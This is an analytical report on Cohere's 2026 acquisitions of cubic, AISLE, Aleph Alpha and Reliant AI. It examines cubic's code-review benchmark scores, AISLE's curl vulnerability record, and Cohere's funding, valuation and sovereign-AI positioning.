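Three reports from 2026 give results for cubic, two of them by employees of rival companies. Sood (2026) published a table in March in *We Submitted CodeAnt AI to an Independent Benchmark*, and Dominguez published a chart on 6 April. Butler (2026) copied the top of the leaderboard into *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark*, published on 30 July.

| Date | Part | Precision | Recall | F1 | cubic's place |
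| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| March 2026 | Offline | 29.9% | 69.3% | 41.8% | 7th |
| 6 April 2026 | Offline | Not given | Not given | About 61% | 1st of the 7 tools shown |
| 30 July 2026 | Online | 72.6% | 49.3% | 58.7% | 3rd |

The F1 scores for March and July follow from the formula:

- March: 2 × 29.9 × 69.3 ÷ (29.9 + 69.3) = 41.8
- July: 2 × 72.6 × 49.3 ÷ (72.6 + 49.3) = 58.7

Butler states that the July table is from the online part. The March table appears to be from the offline part, although Sood presents its scores as results from more than 200,000 real pull requests, which would make them online scores. Its F1 scores for Augment (53.8 per cent), Qodo (47.9) and Cursor (44.9) exactly match those shmulc gives for the offline part. All 11 of its recall figures are also consistent with a list of 137 problems, which is short enough to fit 50 pull requests. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks*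 counts 173 problems in the offline part, so Martian has probably lengthened the list since.

If the list had 137 problems in March, cubic found 95 of them, more than any other tool in Sood's table. It reported about 318 findings in total, or more than six per pull request, and about 223 of those matched nothing on the list. Some of the 223 were probably real bugs that the list had missed. Such gaps lower the scores of the tools that report the most findings more than those of other tools. Sood reports that Martian built its first list from the test sets of two vendors, Augment and Greptile, and later confirmed that some problems it had scored as false positives were real.

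The chart Dominguez published in April is also from the offline part, since its bars for Cursor, Greptile and Graphite match their offline scores. Those three scores barely moved between the two reports, so a new list or a new judge is unlikely to explain cubic's 19-point rise. The reviews cubic submitted must have changed and become more precise, because at 29.9 per cent precision even a tool that found every problem would score only 46 per cent. If cubic still found 95 problems, it would have needed to cut its findings from 318 to about 174 to reach 61 per cent.

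Dominguez doesn't explain what cubic changed. It may have improved the product for everyone, or submitted a setting that customers rarely use. The setting can make a large difference to the score. Qodo reports that its production version scored 47.9 per cent, while Qodo Extended, a research preview with more agents, scored 64.3 per cent. A company can also tune its reviewer to the test, because Martian publishes the list of problems along with the rest of its code. Plushcap's *Code Review Bench*, a summary of Martian's launch post, gives this danger as a main reason for adding the online part.

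The precision figures in the March and July rows, 30 and 73 per cent, are not directly comparable because the measure also changed. Other tools' F1 scores rose by similar amounts to cubic's over the same period. Greptile's went from 40.6 per cent to 60.8 and Devin's from 42.9 to 58.6, while cubic's rose by 16.9 points. CodeRabbit allows a cleaner comparison because its two scores date from about the same time. It scored about 31 per cent offline in Dominguez's chart but 51.2 per cent online in January and February, according to *CodeRabbit tops the first independent AI code review benchmark* (Bansal, 2026).

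Online scores also rose during the year. CodeRabbit's online precision rose from 49.2 per cent to 64.9 by the end of July, while its recall fell slightly. Neither Bansal nor shmulc gives an online score for cubic from the start of the year, so its progress online is unknown. In the July table, a few months before the sale, cubic was level with the leading tools, 2.1 points behind Greptile in first place and 0.1 ahead of Devin in fourth. Martian updates the leaderboard continuously, so the order may have changed by November.

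### How seven companies came first

Between February and July 2026, at least seven companies led some version of Code Review Bench, and their claims were mostly compatible. Augment led the offline part at launch. CodeRabbit and Baz, a much smaller Israeli company, each led the online part on F1 score, depending on how many pull requests a tool needed to qualify. Baz scored 52.5 per cent to CodeRabbit's 51.2, but shmulc notes that Baz's score was based on 790 pull requests, compared with nearly 300,000 for CodeRabbit. Baz also published a ranking by F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, which is Baz's strength.

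Qodo first claimed to lead only on the hardest bugs, then claimed the overall offline lead with its research preview. CodeAnt AI came third overall but first in some categories. Greptile led the online part in July.

cubic's own first place depends partly on who is in the chart. Dominguez shows seven tools and leaves out Augment and Qodo Extended, which had scored 53.8 and 64.3 per cent offline in March. If Qodo Extended kept its score, cubic was second in April. Dominguez also writes that cubic's lead over the runner-up exceeds the runner-up's lead over the tool in last place. On his own numbers it's smaller, 16 points against 29.

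Vercel's advertisement for cubic, *#1 ranked AI code reviews*, goes further and calls it the top reviewer "on every independent benchmark". That claim was false by July, when cubic was third in the online part. Vercel's investment arm was one of cubic's early backers.

### What a later edit proves

An online score relies on developers changing their code when a comment is right and leaving it alone when the comment is wrong. In the invoice example, a developer who gets the false warning about a crash might add an unnecessary check because that takes less time than proving the warning wrong. The false positive would then count as a right finding. Another developer might agree with a finding but leave the fix for a later pull request, and the finding would count as wrong. Developers also sometimes change a line for reasons unrelated to the tool's comment on it.

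If cubic and the human reviewers all miss the leak, nobody fixes it, and online recall never counts it. A tool could therefore have perfect online recall on a pull request that exposes every customer's invoices. The tool's own comments also prompt many of the fixes, so persuading people to act raises its recall. According to Qodo, Martian calls these measures proxies for precision and recall. Martian also considers direct comparison between tools unreliable, because each runs on a different mix of projects, programming languages and users.

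Coding agents weaken the assumption further. According to Plushcap, Martian studied more than 500,000 pull requests and described some projects where people engage with the tool's comments and others where automation does nearly everything. An agent told to address every comment will edit code even in response to false positives. This may partly explain why online precision rose in 2026, and it may have affected cubic's own figures, since developers may have passed some of the comments they "addressed" to an agent.

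Tests with stricter labels have produced much lower scores. Atlas' *Evaluation Rubrics and Benchmarks for AI Code Review* (2026) cites SWRBench, an academic test on 1,000 pull requests that its makers checked by hand, half of them without known bugs. The best F1 score was 19.4 per cent, from a setup using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because that model dates from 2025 and Atlas gives no score for cubic, the result doesn't show that cubic would do as badly now. Still, an F1 score near 60 per cent on Code Review Bench doesn't predict how cubic would do on a particular team's code. Atlas recommends that a team run a reviewer on its own last 50 merged pull requests and judge the comments itself.

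### Bug Bench

cubic also runs a ranking called Bug Bench, which can look like further evidence about its reviewer but isn't. As Sanglé-Ferrière describes it, Bug Bench ranks the models behind coding agents by how often cubic's reviews find bugs in their code. It takes the reviewer's judgement as given. If one model tends to make mistakes that cubic can't detect, that model will rank too high, and a model whose unusual style triggers false positives will rank too low. (Cursor has a test with nearly the same name, BugBench, which it uses to measure its own reviewer.)

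### Evidence on security flaws

Cohere wants cubic's team for secure coding, so the security results matter more to it than the overall score. CodeAnt AI's *The #1 Ranked AI Code Reviewer* reports that cubic came fourth in the security category of Martian's test, with a precision of 37.5 per cent and an F1 score of 54.5 per cent. It was the only tool in the table with a recall of 100 per cent.

The sample is tiny, however. Every recall figure in that table is one third, two thirds or 100%, which suggests that the category had only three known problems. With so few, one lucky or unlucky finding can change the ranking. cubic probably found all three and posted five other findings. CodeAnt AI tied for first with Qodo Extended by finding two of the three with one false positive. For an online shop with a leak in its invoice page, cubic's result could well be the better one, since dismissing five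 comments takes a few minutes and a missed leak can expose every customer.

Dominguez credits cubic with finding 11 critical vulnerabilities that human reviewers had missed in a plugin made by the internet company Cloudflare and already used on an American government website. He says cubic can spend 24 hours on a bug that is hard to find, far longer than an ordinary review takes. As support, he quotes Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, who wrote of one new vulnerability "in addition to the 10 we reported within the first day". The quotation doesn't mention cubic, and "we" most naturally means Vercel, which competes with Cloudflare. cubic may have done the searching for Vercel, but the quotation alone doesn't show how many of the 11 it found.

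## AISLE, the security company whose purchase closed the same day

AISLE looks for unreported vulnerabilities in software already in use. Its record is easier to check than cubic's, because the maintainers of that software decide whether its reports are right. Ondrej Vlcek, a former chief executive of the Czech antivirus company Avast, founded AISLE in 2024 with the security specialist Jaya Baloo and the AI researcher Stanislav Fort.

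On 15 October 2026 Cohere announced that it had signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE. Such a letter usually sets out a deal's main terms before the two sides sign a binding contract. BNN Bloomberg's *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026) noted that Cohere gave no price, structure or closing date. Cohere announced that the sale was complete less than a month later, on 13 November, in the same post as the purchase of cubic. But AISLE dated its notice of the sale 10 November and told customers that it would serve them as Cohere Cyber from that day, so the two purchases may have closed a few days apart.

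### Finding, checking and repairing

AISLE's system searches code that is already merged, as cubic's codebase scans do. Cohere said in its October announcement that the system finds possible vulnerabilities, checks that they are real and helps repair them. It combines general-purpose language models with specialised security knowledge and tools for analysing large amounts of code.

Checking suspected flaws before reporting them saves maintainers the most trouble, because a maintainer may need hours to discover that a plausible report is wrong. One way to check a suspected flaw is to run the program on an input designed to trigger it. If the program crashes or leaks data, the maintainer receives a demonstration along with the report. AISLE's October product update included proofs that an attacker could exploit a finding.

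AISLE argues that the system around the model matters more than the model, which Fort (2026) calls the "System over Model" thesis in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. He also advertises a one-time audit that can run in the cloud, on a customer's own premises or in an air-gapped network, so AISLE's software must work with models that customers run themselves. Neither Fort's article nor AISLE's customer story about curl names the models that produced the results.

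### What a CVE proves

AISLE measures its success mainly in CVEs, the numbered entries in the public register of known vulnerabilities. These numbers let software makers, users and security teams refer to the same flaw. AISLE's record is best documented for curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. AISLE says more than 30 billion devices contain curl.

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, explains how the project handles a security report in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The reporter submits it privately, and several members of a team of seven maintainers examine the claim, which can take from a few hours to several days. They dismiss most reports, and some of the others turn out to be ordinary bugs. If the flaw is a vulnerability, the team and the reporter agree on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and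 work out a first fix.

A CVE in curl therefore shows that experienced outsiders examined a finding and accepted it, but the flaw may still be trivial. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complains that AI models now find strange combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use. The project can't ignore the least serious vulnerabilities, because somebody else would then register them through the CVE programme's appeals process.

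### AISLE's results in curl

The curl project fixed 24 vulnerabilities in version 8.23.0, which Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl 8.23.0* on 14 October. Cohere says AISLE found 18 of them, and AISLE's public list of discoveries gives a CVE number for each. In several cases, curl could send login details to the wrong server, for example when one website redirected it to another.

Stenberg's release notes don't name the finders, but he confirmed AISLE's larger total the same day. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company with 35 CVEs in about a year, more than any other group or individual has found in curl. AISLE's announcements add up to the same number: five by the time curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports, six in June 2026, six in September and 18 in October.

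The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the September release, not the October one. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that three CVEs were waiting for the next release. Anthropic's Mythos, a model especially good at finding vulnerabilities, could not "find any more", and OpenAI's Codex Security had returned an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and had sent 29 reports by the next day. Six became CVEs, all of which the curl team rated low severity.

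AISLE says in its customer story that one of the 29 reports was a false positive and the rest described real bugs. Precision was 28 out of 29, or 97 per cent, if every real bug counts, and six out of 29, or 21 per cent, if only vulnerabilities count.

This was a better test than most vendors' comparisons because Stenberg had published the other tools' empty results before AISLE started, and the curl team judged the findings. Still, the conditions were not equal. Mythos had already found one vulnerability in curl in the spring, so "any more" meant beyond what it had reported before. AISLE had also scanned curl before, but its own staff ran its system. The published accounts don't give the computing time or human effort behind any of the results.

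The October release also fixed a more serious flaw than any of AISLE's 18, one that Anthropic had reported on 15 September. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's new scanner for open-source software. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, describes it as one of the most serious vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. It was a use-after-free, meaning that curl kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, when other data could already be stored there. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own instructions and run them on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The attack needed an upload of about 135 kilobytes, detailed knowledge of the victim's system and a good deal of luck, so the curl team rated the flaw high rather than critical.

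AISLE's list doesn't include this flaw, but it gives severity scores out of ten for the company's 18 finds from October. On the usual scale, one is high, ten are medium and seven are low. These scores can be higher than the curl team's ratings. The team rated all six September flaws low, but one of them has a score of 7.4 on AISLE's list, which would normally count as high.

AISLE's own results also show that an empty list proves little. Its August scan covered all of curl, yet AISLE reported 18 more vulnerabilities in time for the October release. Unless most of these were in code written during those few weeks, the August scan missed many of them. AISLE says it improved its product in late summer, which may explain the difference. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain, so neither AISLE's recall nor its rivals' is known.

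The figures support Stenberg's statement that AISLE has found more in curl than anyone else. They can't show that AISLE would beat Anthropic's scanner on a bank's software, or on the same budget. Stenberg adds that people and AI systems scan curl every day, but he can't tell how many, so the number of unsuccessful attempts is unknown.

### More than 500 CVEs

Cohere reports that AISLE found more than 500 vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE catalog, across more than 100 codebases, during its first year of public operation. These include all 12 fixed in the January 2026 security release of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The total is the company's own figure, as Brejlová notes in *Kanadský globální hráč dokončil akvizici českého startupu Aisle* on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz. Anyone can look up the entries, so a large exaggeration would be easy to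 expose.

The total better indicates how many flaws AISLE finds than how dangerous they are. AISLE's list has 142 CVEs for November 2026, of which 125 are in FFmpeg, a program that processes audio and video. Some could let a malicious file write outside the memory set aside for it, which attackers can sometimes use to take over a program. Many others only waste memory or make FFmpeg crash. Finding one critical flaw in a bank's login system may do more good than finding 50 such crashes.

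### Why repair is the slower half

Every accepted report creates work for the maintainers. curl has one full-time developer and otherwise relies on volunteers. After fixing the 24 vulnerabilities in October, Stenberg also had to apply the fixes to three older versions that some users still run. This took 55 separate patches, he writes in his weekly letter, *Daniel's week*, of 16 October 2026. By then, two days after the release, the team had confirmed another five vulnerabilities.

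Four days later Stenberg announced that from 26 October people should report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly. More than 90 per cent of recent submissions were below high severity, and the main maintainers were overloaded. Public reports let more people help assess a flaw and check the fix, but attackers can read about the flaw before users have a corrected version. Stenberg accepts this risk for the less serious flaws because he sees no way to avoid it.

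Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody repairs it, and an attacker with a similar tool may find it too. Even a repair can give attackers clues to other flaws. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl publishes a set of fixes, researchers feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. A hurried repair that covers only one of two related flaws can draw attention to the other.

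The gap is wider across open-source software. Anthropic has used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects as part of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. At an early stage of the scanning, The Next Web reported 1,094 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity, of which only 97 (about nine per cent) had been patched.

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws, but it doesn't clearly show how far maintainers have caught up since. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger after five months, found many discrepancies and noted that the published entries were still a small fraction of the findings.

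AISLE's work on curl includes fixing bugs. In September it reported 160 bugs that were not vulnerabilities, many with patches attached. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 25 September 2026 that the team agreed most were genuine and was taking its time choosing which to fix. AISLE has since said that all 160 are fixed. Stenberg also ranked Joshua Rogers, who works for AISLE, fourth by number of changes made to curl in 2026.

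curl accepted those changes, which is good evidence that AISLE can help with repairs but weaker evidence that its software can do so alone. Cohere calls AISLE's systems autonomous, while Stenberg credits accurate findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans". If each customer needs as much attention from AISLE's engineers as curl received, a company of 50 people can't serve many customers at once. Customers also have to review every patch, so an automatic repair tool can move the delay from writing fixes to checking them.

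### Cohere Cyber

Cohere turned AISLE into a new business, Cohere Cyber, which Vlcek leads as senior vice president. Cohere promises a "substantial long-term investment" in Prague, which is to become its global centre for AI cybersecurity and autonomous security systems. It has not said how much it will invest, and Brejlová points out that Vlcek did not say how many people the new division would employ.

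Baloo became Cohere's chief information security officer, responsible for protecting the company itself. Cohere announced her appointment on 12 November and called her the first person to hold the post. Brejlová reports that Baloo is also chief information officer, a title that does not appear in Cohere's announcements.

As vice president for AI security, Fort leads Cohere's research in that field and joins the teams that develop and train its models. Cohere wants to explore whether hard security problems can help test and improve those models. Such problems suit training when a computer can check the answer. If the answer is that a certain file will crash a program, the trainers can run the program on that file and reward the model only if the program crashes. Flaws like the invoice leak are harder to check, because a judge has to know who should be allowed to see what.

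Cohere's plans for customers include detecting threats and monitoring AI agents at work, which goes beyond what AISLE has demonstrated. AISLE's published record is mainly about flaws in code, though it has one product closer to live defence, a firewall that checks outside software packages. AISLE says that on 21 October the firewall caught a version of the package litellm, designed to steal passwords and other credentials, three minutes after its release.

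AISLE's thesis also gives Cohere a commercial reason for the purchase. If the surrounding system matters more than the model, Cohere could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI in security without having the strongest model. Cohere could test this by running AISLE's system with its own Command models and then with a rival's, on the same code and budget, and comparing how many vulnerabilities the maintainers accept.

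## The earlier deals with Aleph Alpha and Reliant AI

Before it bought AISLE and cubic, Cohere agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and bought Reliant AI, a startup in Montreal and Berlin whose software analyses data for drug companies. The merger is by far the largest of the four deals, and one of Aleph Alpha's owners promised to invest in Cohere as part of it.

### The merger with Aleph Alpha

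Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026 that they would combine, and they publicly call the deal a merger. But Riehl (2026) notes in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that a source familiar with the deal told BetaKit in April that Cohere, the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. The reported split of shares, with about 90 per cent of the combined company going to Cohere's owners and about 10 per cent to Aleph Alpha's, fits that account.

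The Financial Times put the value of the combined company at around $20 billion. A headline such as Deutscher's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (2026) is easy to misread as saying that Cohere is paying that amount. On the reported split, Aleph Alpha's owners would get a share worth about $2 billion.

That is a high price relative to Aleph Alpha's sales. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, puts Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue at less than one million euros and Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million. Aleph Alpha may have grown a lot since 2023, but if it hadn't, it would contribute about half a per cent of the combined revenue and get ten per cent of the shares. Cohere must have wanted something besides revenue, most likely Aleph Alpha's researchers, its standing with German public bodies and its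 backers.

Aleph Alpha once tried to build models that could compete with the best in the world. According to CFi.CN, it has since turned to software that helps organisations fit AI into their existing systems. But it still makes models, and at the start of October it released one called Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, as dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported. Cohere will therefore have to decide whether to keep Kolibri alongside its own Command models or move Kolibri's developers to Command.

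Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, announced the final terms on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. The combined company is to keep the name Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. Riehl reports that it will have more than 1,000 employees. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, becomes chief operating officer, and Samuel Weinbach, one of its co-founders, becomes chief research officer. Weinbach's appointment puts a German in charge of research at a company founded by Canadians, which is more influence than a ten per cent shareholding would normally bring.

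### Whether the merger has closed

Signing a merger agreement commits both sides to its terms, but ownership changes only at closing, after regulators have approved the deal and the companies have met any other conditions. In September the companies still needed regulatory approval, and closing was due later in the year.

The two accounts published on 13 November differ on whether the Aleph Alpha merger was complete. Cohere wrote in its post announcing the cubic purchase that it had "completed four strategic M&A transactions this year" and counted Aleph Alpha among them. Scott wrote on BetaKit the same day that the merger was in its final stages.

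Neither remark cites new evidence. In Cohere's post, the name Aleph Alpha links to the September announcement of the signing, and Scott's phrase links to Riehl's September article. On 29 October, after those two sources but before either remark, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026) described Cohere as still "in the final steps" of the acquisition.

The headcount suggests that Scott was right. He put Cohere's workforce at more than 800 in November, but the merger was supposed to take it above 1,000, so his figure probably leaves out Aleph Alpha's staff. Neither Cohere nor Aleph Alpha appears to have announced a closing by early December. That would be odd if the merger had closed, because Cohere announced the completion of its much smaller purchase of AISLE, a company of 50 people. Most likely, Cohere used "completed" loosely, to include a deal whose terms were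 final, and the merger was still awaiting its last formalities on 13 November.

Until the deal closes, Aleph Alpha remains a separate company with its own customer contracts. A regulator can still attach conditions to the deal or, less likely, block it.

### Schwarz Group, as owner, investor and supplier

As part of the deal announced in April, Schwarz Group pledged to invest €500 million (about $600 million) in the combined company and to lead its next funding round. Schwarz Group is a German retail company that owns the Lidl supermarkets and holds shares in Aleph Alpha.

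Schwarz also has a cloud business, STACKIT, which CFi.CN reports will supply the combined company with computing power. Schwarz is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips. STACKIT would help Cohere serve customers that want control over their AI but have no suitable machines of their own. When a German hospital rents from an American cloud company, American authorities can use the 2018 CLOUD Act to order that company to hand over the hospital's data, even if it is stored outside the United States. If the hospital ran Cohere's model on STACKIT, a German company would hold the data in Germany.

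The arrangement makes it harder to infer from Schwarz's investment how highly it values Cohere. Schwarz gets shares in exchange for its part of Aleph Alpha, buys more with cash, and may earn some of that cash back when Cohere pays STACKIT for computing. Other investors may also have good reasons to want Cohere to grow, even if their shares turn out to be a poor investment. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, and Bell Canada, whose investment arm Bell Ventures is a new shareholder, is a Cohere customer.

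### The C$7 billion round

On 29 October Cohere announced the "initial close" of its Series E, its fifth main round of selling shares to investors. An initial close means that some investors have committed and others can join later. The target for the round was C$7 billion, or about US$5 billion at an exchange rate of about C$1.40 to the American dollar. In early September, the Globe and Mail had reported that Cohere was close to raising between US$2 billion and US$3 billion.

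It is not known how much of this Cohere has. Dina (2026), in *'Frontier fatalism'*, writes that the company declined to give the committed amount, though its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". Scott also described most of the round as secured when Cohere bought cubic. "Most" could mean anything above C$3.5 billion. The two investments with published sizes, Schwarz's and the Canadian government's, total at most about C$2.4 billion, and the government is paying in stages. The rest must come from investors that have not published the size of their investments, including Nvidia, Bell Ventures, Inovia Capital, Bullhound Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures, owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco.

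Several valuations of Cohere are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Date | Value | What it covers |
| - | - | - |
| September 2025 | About $7 billion | Cohere after a smaller round |
| April 2026 | About $20 billion | Cohere and Aleph Alpha combined |
| October 2026 | $20.5 billion | Cohere before the new money |
| October 2026 | C$35.7 billion (about $25.5 billion) | Cohere with the full C$7 billion |

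Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) is the source of the first figure. The two October figures are consistent, because they differ by the C$7 billion that Cohere hopes to raise. If the $20.5 billion includes Aleph Alpha, as the April figure did, the valuation hardly changed in six months. Part of the threefold rise since 2025 would then come from adding Aleph Alpha.

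Investors are paying mainly for future growth. Sacra, a private research firm, estimates that Cohere's annual recurring revenue rose from $62 million at the end of 2024 to $240 million in 2025. Cohere reports growth of more than 165 per cent in the year to September 2026. If Sacra's estimates are right and revenue hasn't fallen since, annual recurring revenue in September was between $240 million and about $640 million. A value of $25.5 billion is 40 to 106 times that revenue.

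Cohere also says that it has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year before, which implies that it had about 15 in the autumn of 2025. Revenue grew less than threefold by the company's own account, so the average customer now pays far less. Many of the new customers may be small or still trying the product, or Cohere may have changed what it counts as a customer.

### The Canadian government's stake

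Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced on 29 October that the government would buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere. If the government invests the full amount and the round reaches its target, it will own about 4.5 per cent of the company. Schwarz's €500 million would buy a little over two per cent, on top of whatever it receives for Aleph Alpha.

A 4.5 per cent shareholding is too small to control Cohere by votes, so the conditions attached to the investment matter more. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere has until 2030 to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there. The new jobs would outnumber Cohere's workforce as of November. Cohere also has to stay incorporated and keep a headquarters in Canada,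 invest in research partnerships, and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government is investing in stages and requires regular reports, so it can check progress before each payment.

Carney called the purchase a commercial investment. But he announced it on the first day of a summit between Canada and the European Union, and McLauchlan describes it as part of Carney's effort to form an alliance of middle powers that depend less on the United States. The commercial and political aims can conflict, because a purely commercial investor would want Cohere to put its computers wherever electricity and chips were cheapest, and would not object if an American company bought Cohere at a good price.

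Public bodies had a financial interest in Cohere before this. The federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada joined the 2025 funding round, and the Public Sector Pension Investment Board was already a shareholder. The government had also backed a data centre for the company in Canada. BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre* calls that project the first investment under the country's C$2 billion strategy for sovereign computing. Cohere partnered with CoreWeave, an American cloud company, to build the data centre.

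### Reliant AI

Cohere bought Reliant AI in May 2026, after announcing its merger with Aleph Alpha but before signing it. Reliant had about 30 staff, and its customers included the drug companies GSK of Britain and Ipsen of France. Cohere describes the purchase as a way into biopharma and healthcare. Nobody disputes that this deal is complete.

Drug companies spend much of their research effort reviewing other people's results. A company considering a new asthma treatment, for example, may want to know how existing ones performed. Its analysts may have to find several hundred published trials, read each one, and copy the dose, number of patients, outcome and side effects into a table. Software that fills in the table could save weeks. As with a code reviewer, the hardest errors to notice are omissions, because a missing trial leaves no gap in the table.

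Cohere plans to combine Reliant's technology with its own workplace platform in a version called North for Pharma. Many drug companies would rather not send patients' records, unpublished trial results or details of compounds they have not yet patented to an outside supplier's servers. Sacra estimates that about 85 per cent of Cohere's revenue already comes from private deployments, in which the software runs in an environment reserved for one customer. Reliant gives Cohere a specialised product, and people who know the drug industry, to offer alongside these deployments.

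Reliant does less to strengthen Cohere's case on national grounds. GSK and Ipsen are European, and Reliant's Berlin office adds to Cohere's presence in Germany, but a drug company choosing a research tool probably cares more about accuracy and confidentiality than about the supplier's nationality.

### Cohere as an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers

Riehl counts Cohere and the French company Mistral as the only leading AI laboratories outside the United States and China, which makes them attractive to customers that don't want either country's laws to govern their supplier. Cohere's customer list gives this argument some support. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) names the Canadian bank RBC, the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, the racing team Aston Martin Aramco and the German submarine maker TKMS. TKMS has obvious reasons to care who can read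 its documents. But it was a customer before the merger closed, so Cohere could evidently win sensitive German business without owning a German company.

The merger adds research staff in Heidelberg, a headquarters in Berlin and an established name with German authorities. It is unclear whether that makes Cohere big enough to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. When asked on stage whether the combined company could be a true rival to them, Weinbach said yes, and that this was why the two companies were joining forces. Carney's office was more cautious. It argued that the investment would let Cohere develop "far more advanced models" and expand its computing, so even a government that was buying shares thought the company still needed both.

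The promised C$1.7 billion of Canadian infrastructure comes to a little over C$400 million a year until 2030. Trinh reports a larger plan, C$4 billion for research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. These sums would make a difference to a company of Cohere's size, but they are less impressive as the budget of a company that has to keep training new models, because each generation loses its value when better ones appear.

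Gomez told reporters that Canada now had the largest AI company outside the United States and China. By valuation, that is barely true and may depend on money Cohere has yet to raise. Mistral's September round valued it at €21 billion, which Riehl converts to C$33.7 billion. Cohere was worth about C$28.7 billion before its round, so it passes Mistral only if it raises more than C$5 billion of the C$7 billion it is seeking.

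Mistral is also the most awkward competitor for Cohere in Europe. A French ministry or a Spanish bank that wants a European supplier can already choose Mistral, which is based in the European Union, while Cohere is based in Canada. After the merger, Cohere's previous owners would still hold about nine tenths of its shares, not counting those issued to new investors, and the company has promised Ottawa to stay incorporated in Canada. Carney presented the investment as a route to AI "built in Canada for the benefit of Canadians". Six weeks earlier, Gomez had promised a "Canadian-German champion". Both descriptions can be accurate while the company is growing in both countries, but they would be harder to reconcile if it had to choose where to cut staff, or which government's contract to serve first when computing capacity was short.

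To answer this concern, Cohere promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" and investment in both countries when the companies signed the merger agreement. The German federal government is also taking a stake for a symbolic one euro, according to *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, a report by the news agency dpa. The stake comes with special rights and may be only a first step. Governments often use token stakes, known as golden shares, to block particular decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer or the removal of an important site. If Germany's rights are of this kind, it will have a say in such decisions. Other European governments would not, so the stake does more to make Cohere acceptable in Germany than in France or Spain.

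Cohere still depends partly on American companies, whichever government has a vote. Nvidia, which designs the chips on which most large models run, is an investor, and CoreWeave was the partner for the Canadian data centre. Moving a customer to STACKIT changes who holds the data, but a German data centre that uses American chips would still need American export licences if the US government decided to require them.

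How much this matters depends on what a European customer is worried about. A bank that doesn't want foreign courts reading its files can run Cohere's model on its own servers, and then Cohere's nationality makes little difference to who can see them. If the bank fears that a supplier will withdraw its product under political pressure, ownership matters a great deal, though the effects would be slower than with an ordinary online service because a model already installed on the bank's servers would keep working as long as the licence allowed. But the bank would lose access to the next version, including fixes for any vulnerabilities found in the old one.

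## How cubic could fit Cohere's sovereign AI platform

Until November, cubic offered little of the control that Cohere sells. It ran on the startup's own servers, worked only with code on GitHub and sent that code to other companies' models. According to Fortune (2026), Aidan Gomez argues that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers and build systems they control from end to end. cubic's customers rented a service that ran on rented models, so Cohere must change a lot before a ministry could use cubic on the same terms as Cohere's other products.

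### The platform and where it runs

In October, Cohere described its platform as combining models, applications for AI agents, secure infrastructure and security features. The platform is built on the Command models. In May 2026 Cohere released Command A+ under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, change and redistribute it. A customer could therefore keep using the model even if Cohere went out of business. Command A+ is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network for each token. This reduces the computing needed, but the machines must still hold the whole model in memory.

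In mid-2026, Cohere also listed North Mini Code, a model for coding agents. By November it was no longer in the model menu on Cohere's website, though Cohere may just have shortened the menu.

Customers' employees use the models through North, and customers choose where the models run. With Model Vault, Cohere runs them in an isolated environment for each customer. The customer doesn't have to manage them, but Cohere can still switch them off. With a private deployment, the software runs on the customer's premises or in a closed-off part of a cloud company's data centre. In an air-gapped network, nobody at Cohere can reach the software.

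cubic could move through these options in stages. Cohere could start by replacing the outside models in cubic's existing cloud service, then offer the reviewer in private clouds, and leave air-gapped networks until last. A bank that objects only to American AI companies receiving its code would get what it wants at the first stage, while an intelligence agency would have to wait for the last.

### A tool for Cohere's engineers or a product for customers

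Cohere has announced only the first of these two uses, as Scott reported. Its general promise about secure software development doesn't commit it to offering customers a version of cubic.

Using cubic internally would take much less work. If Cohere keeps its code on GitHub, its engineers could install cubic as it is. But cubic would then send that code to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of Cohere's main competitors. Their contracts with cubic forbid them to train models on the code, but Cohere may still prefer not to send it. That gives Cohere a reason to try its own models in cubic early, and its engineers' pull requests are a convenient place to test them.

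Even if cubic works well inside Cohere, a product for banks may still be far from ready. Cohere's engineers can use a cloud service and ask cubic's developers for help when it fails, but a customer with an isolated network needs software that its own staff can install, update and repair.

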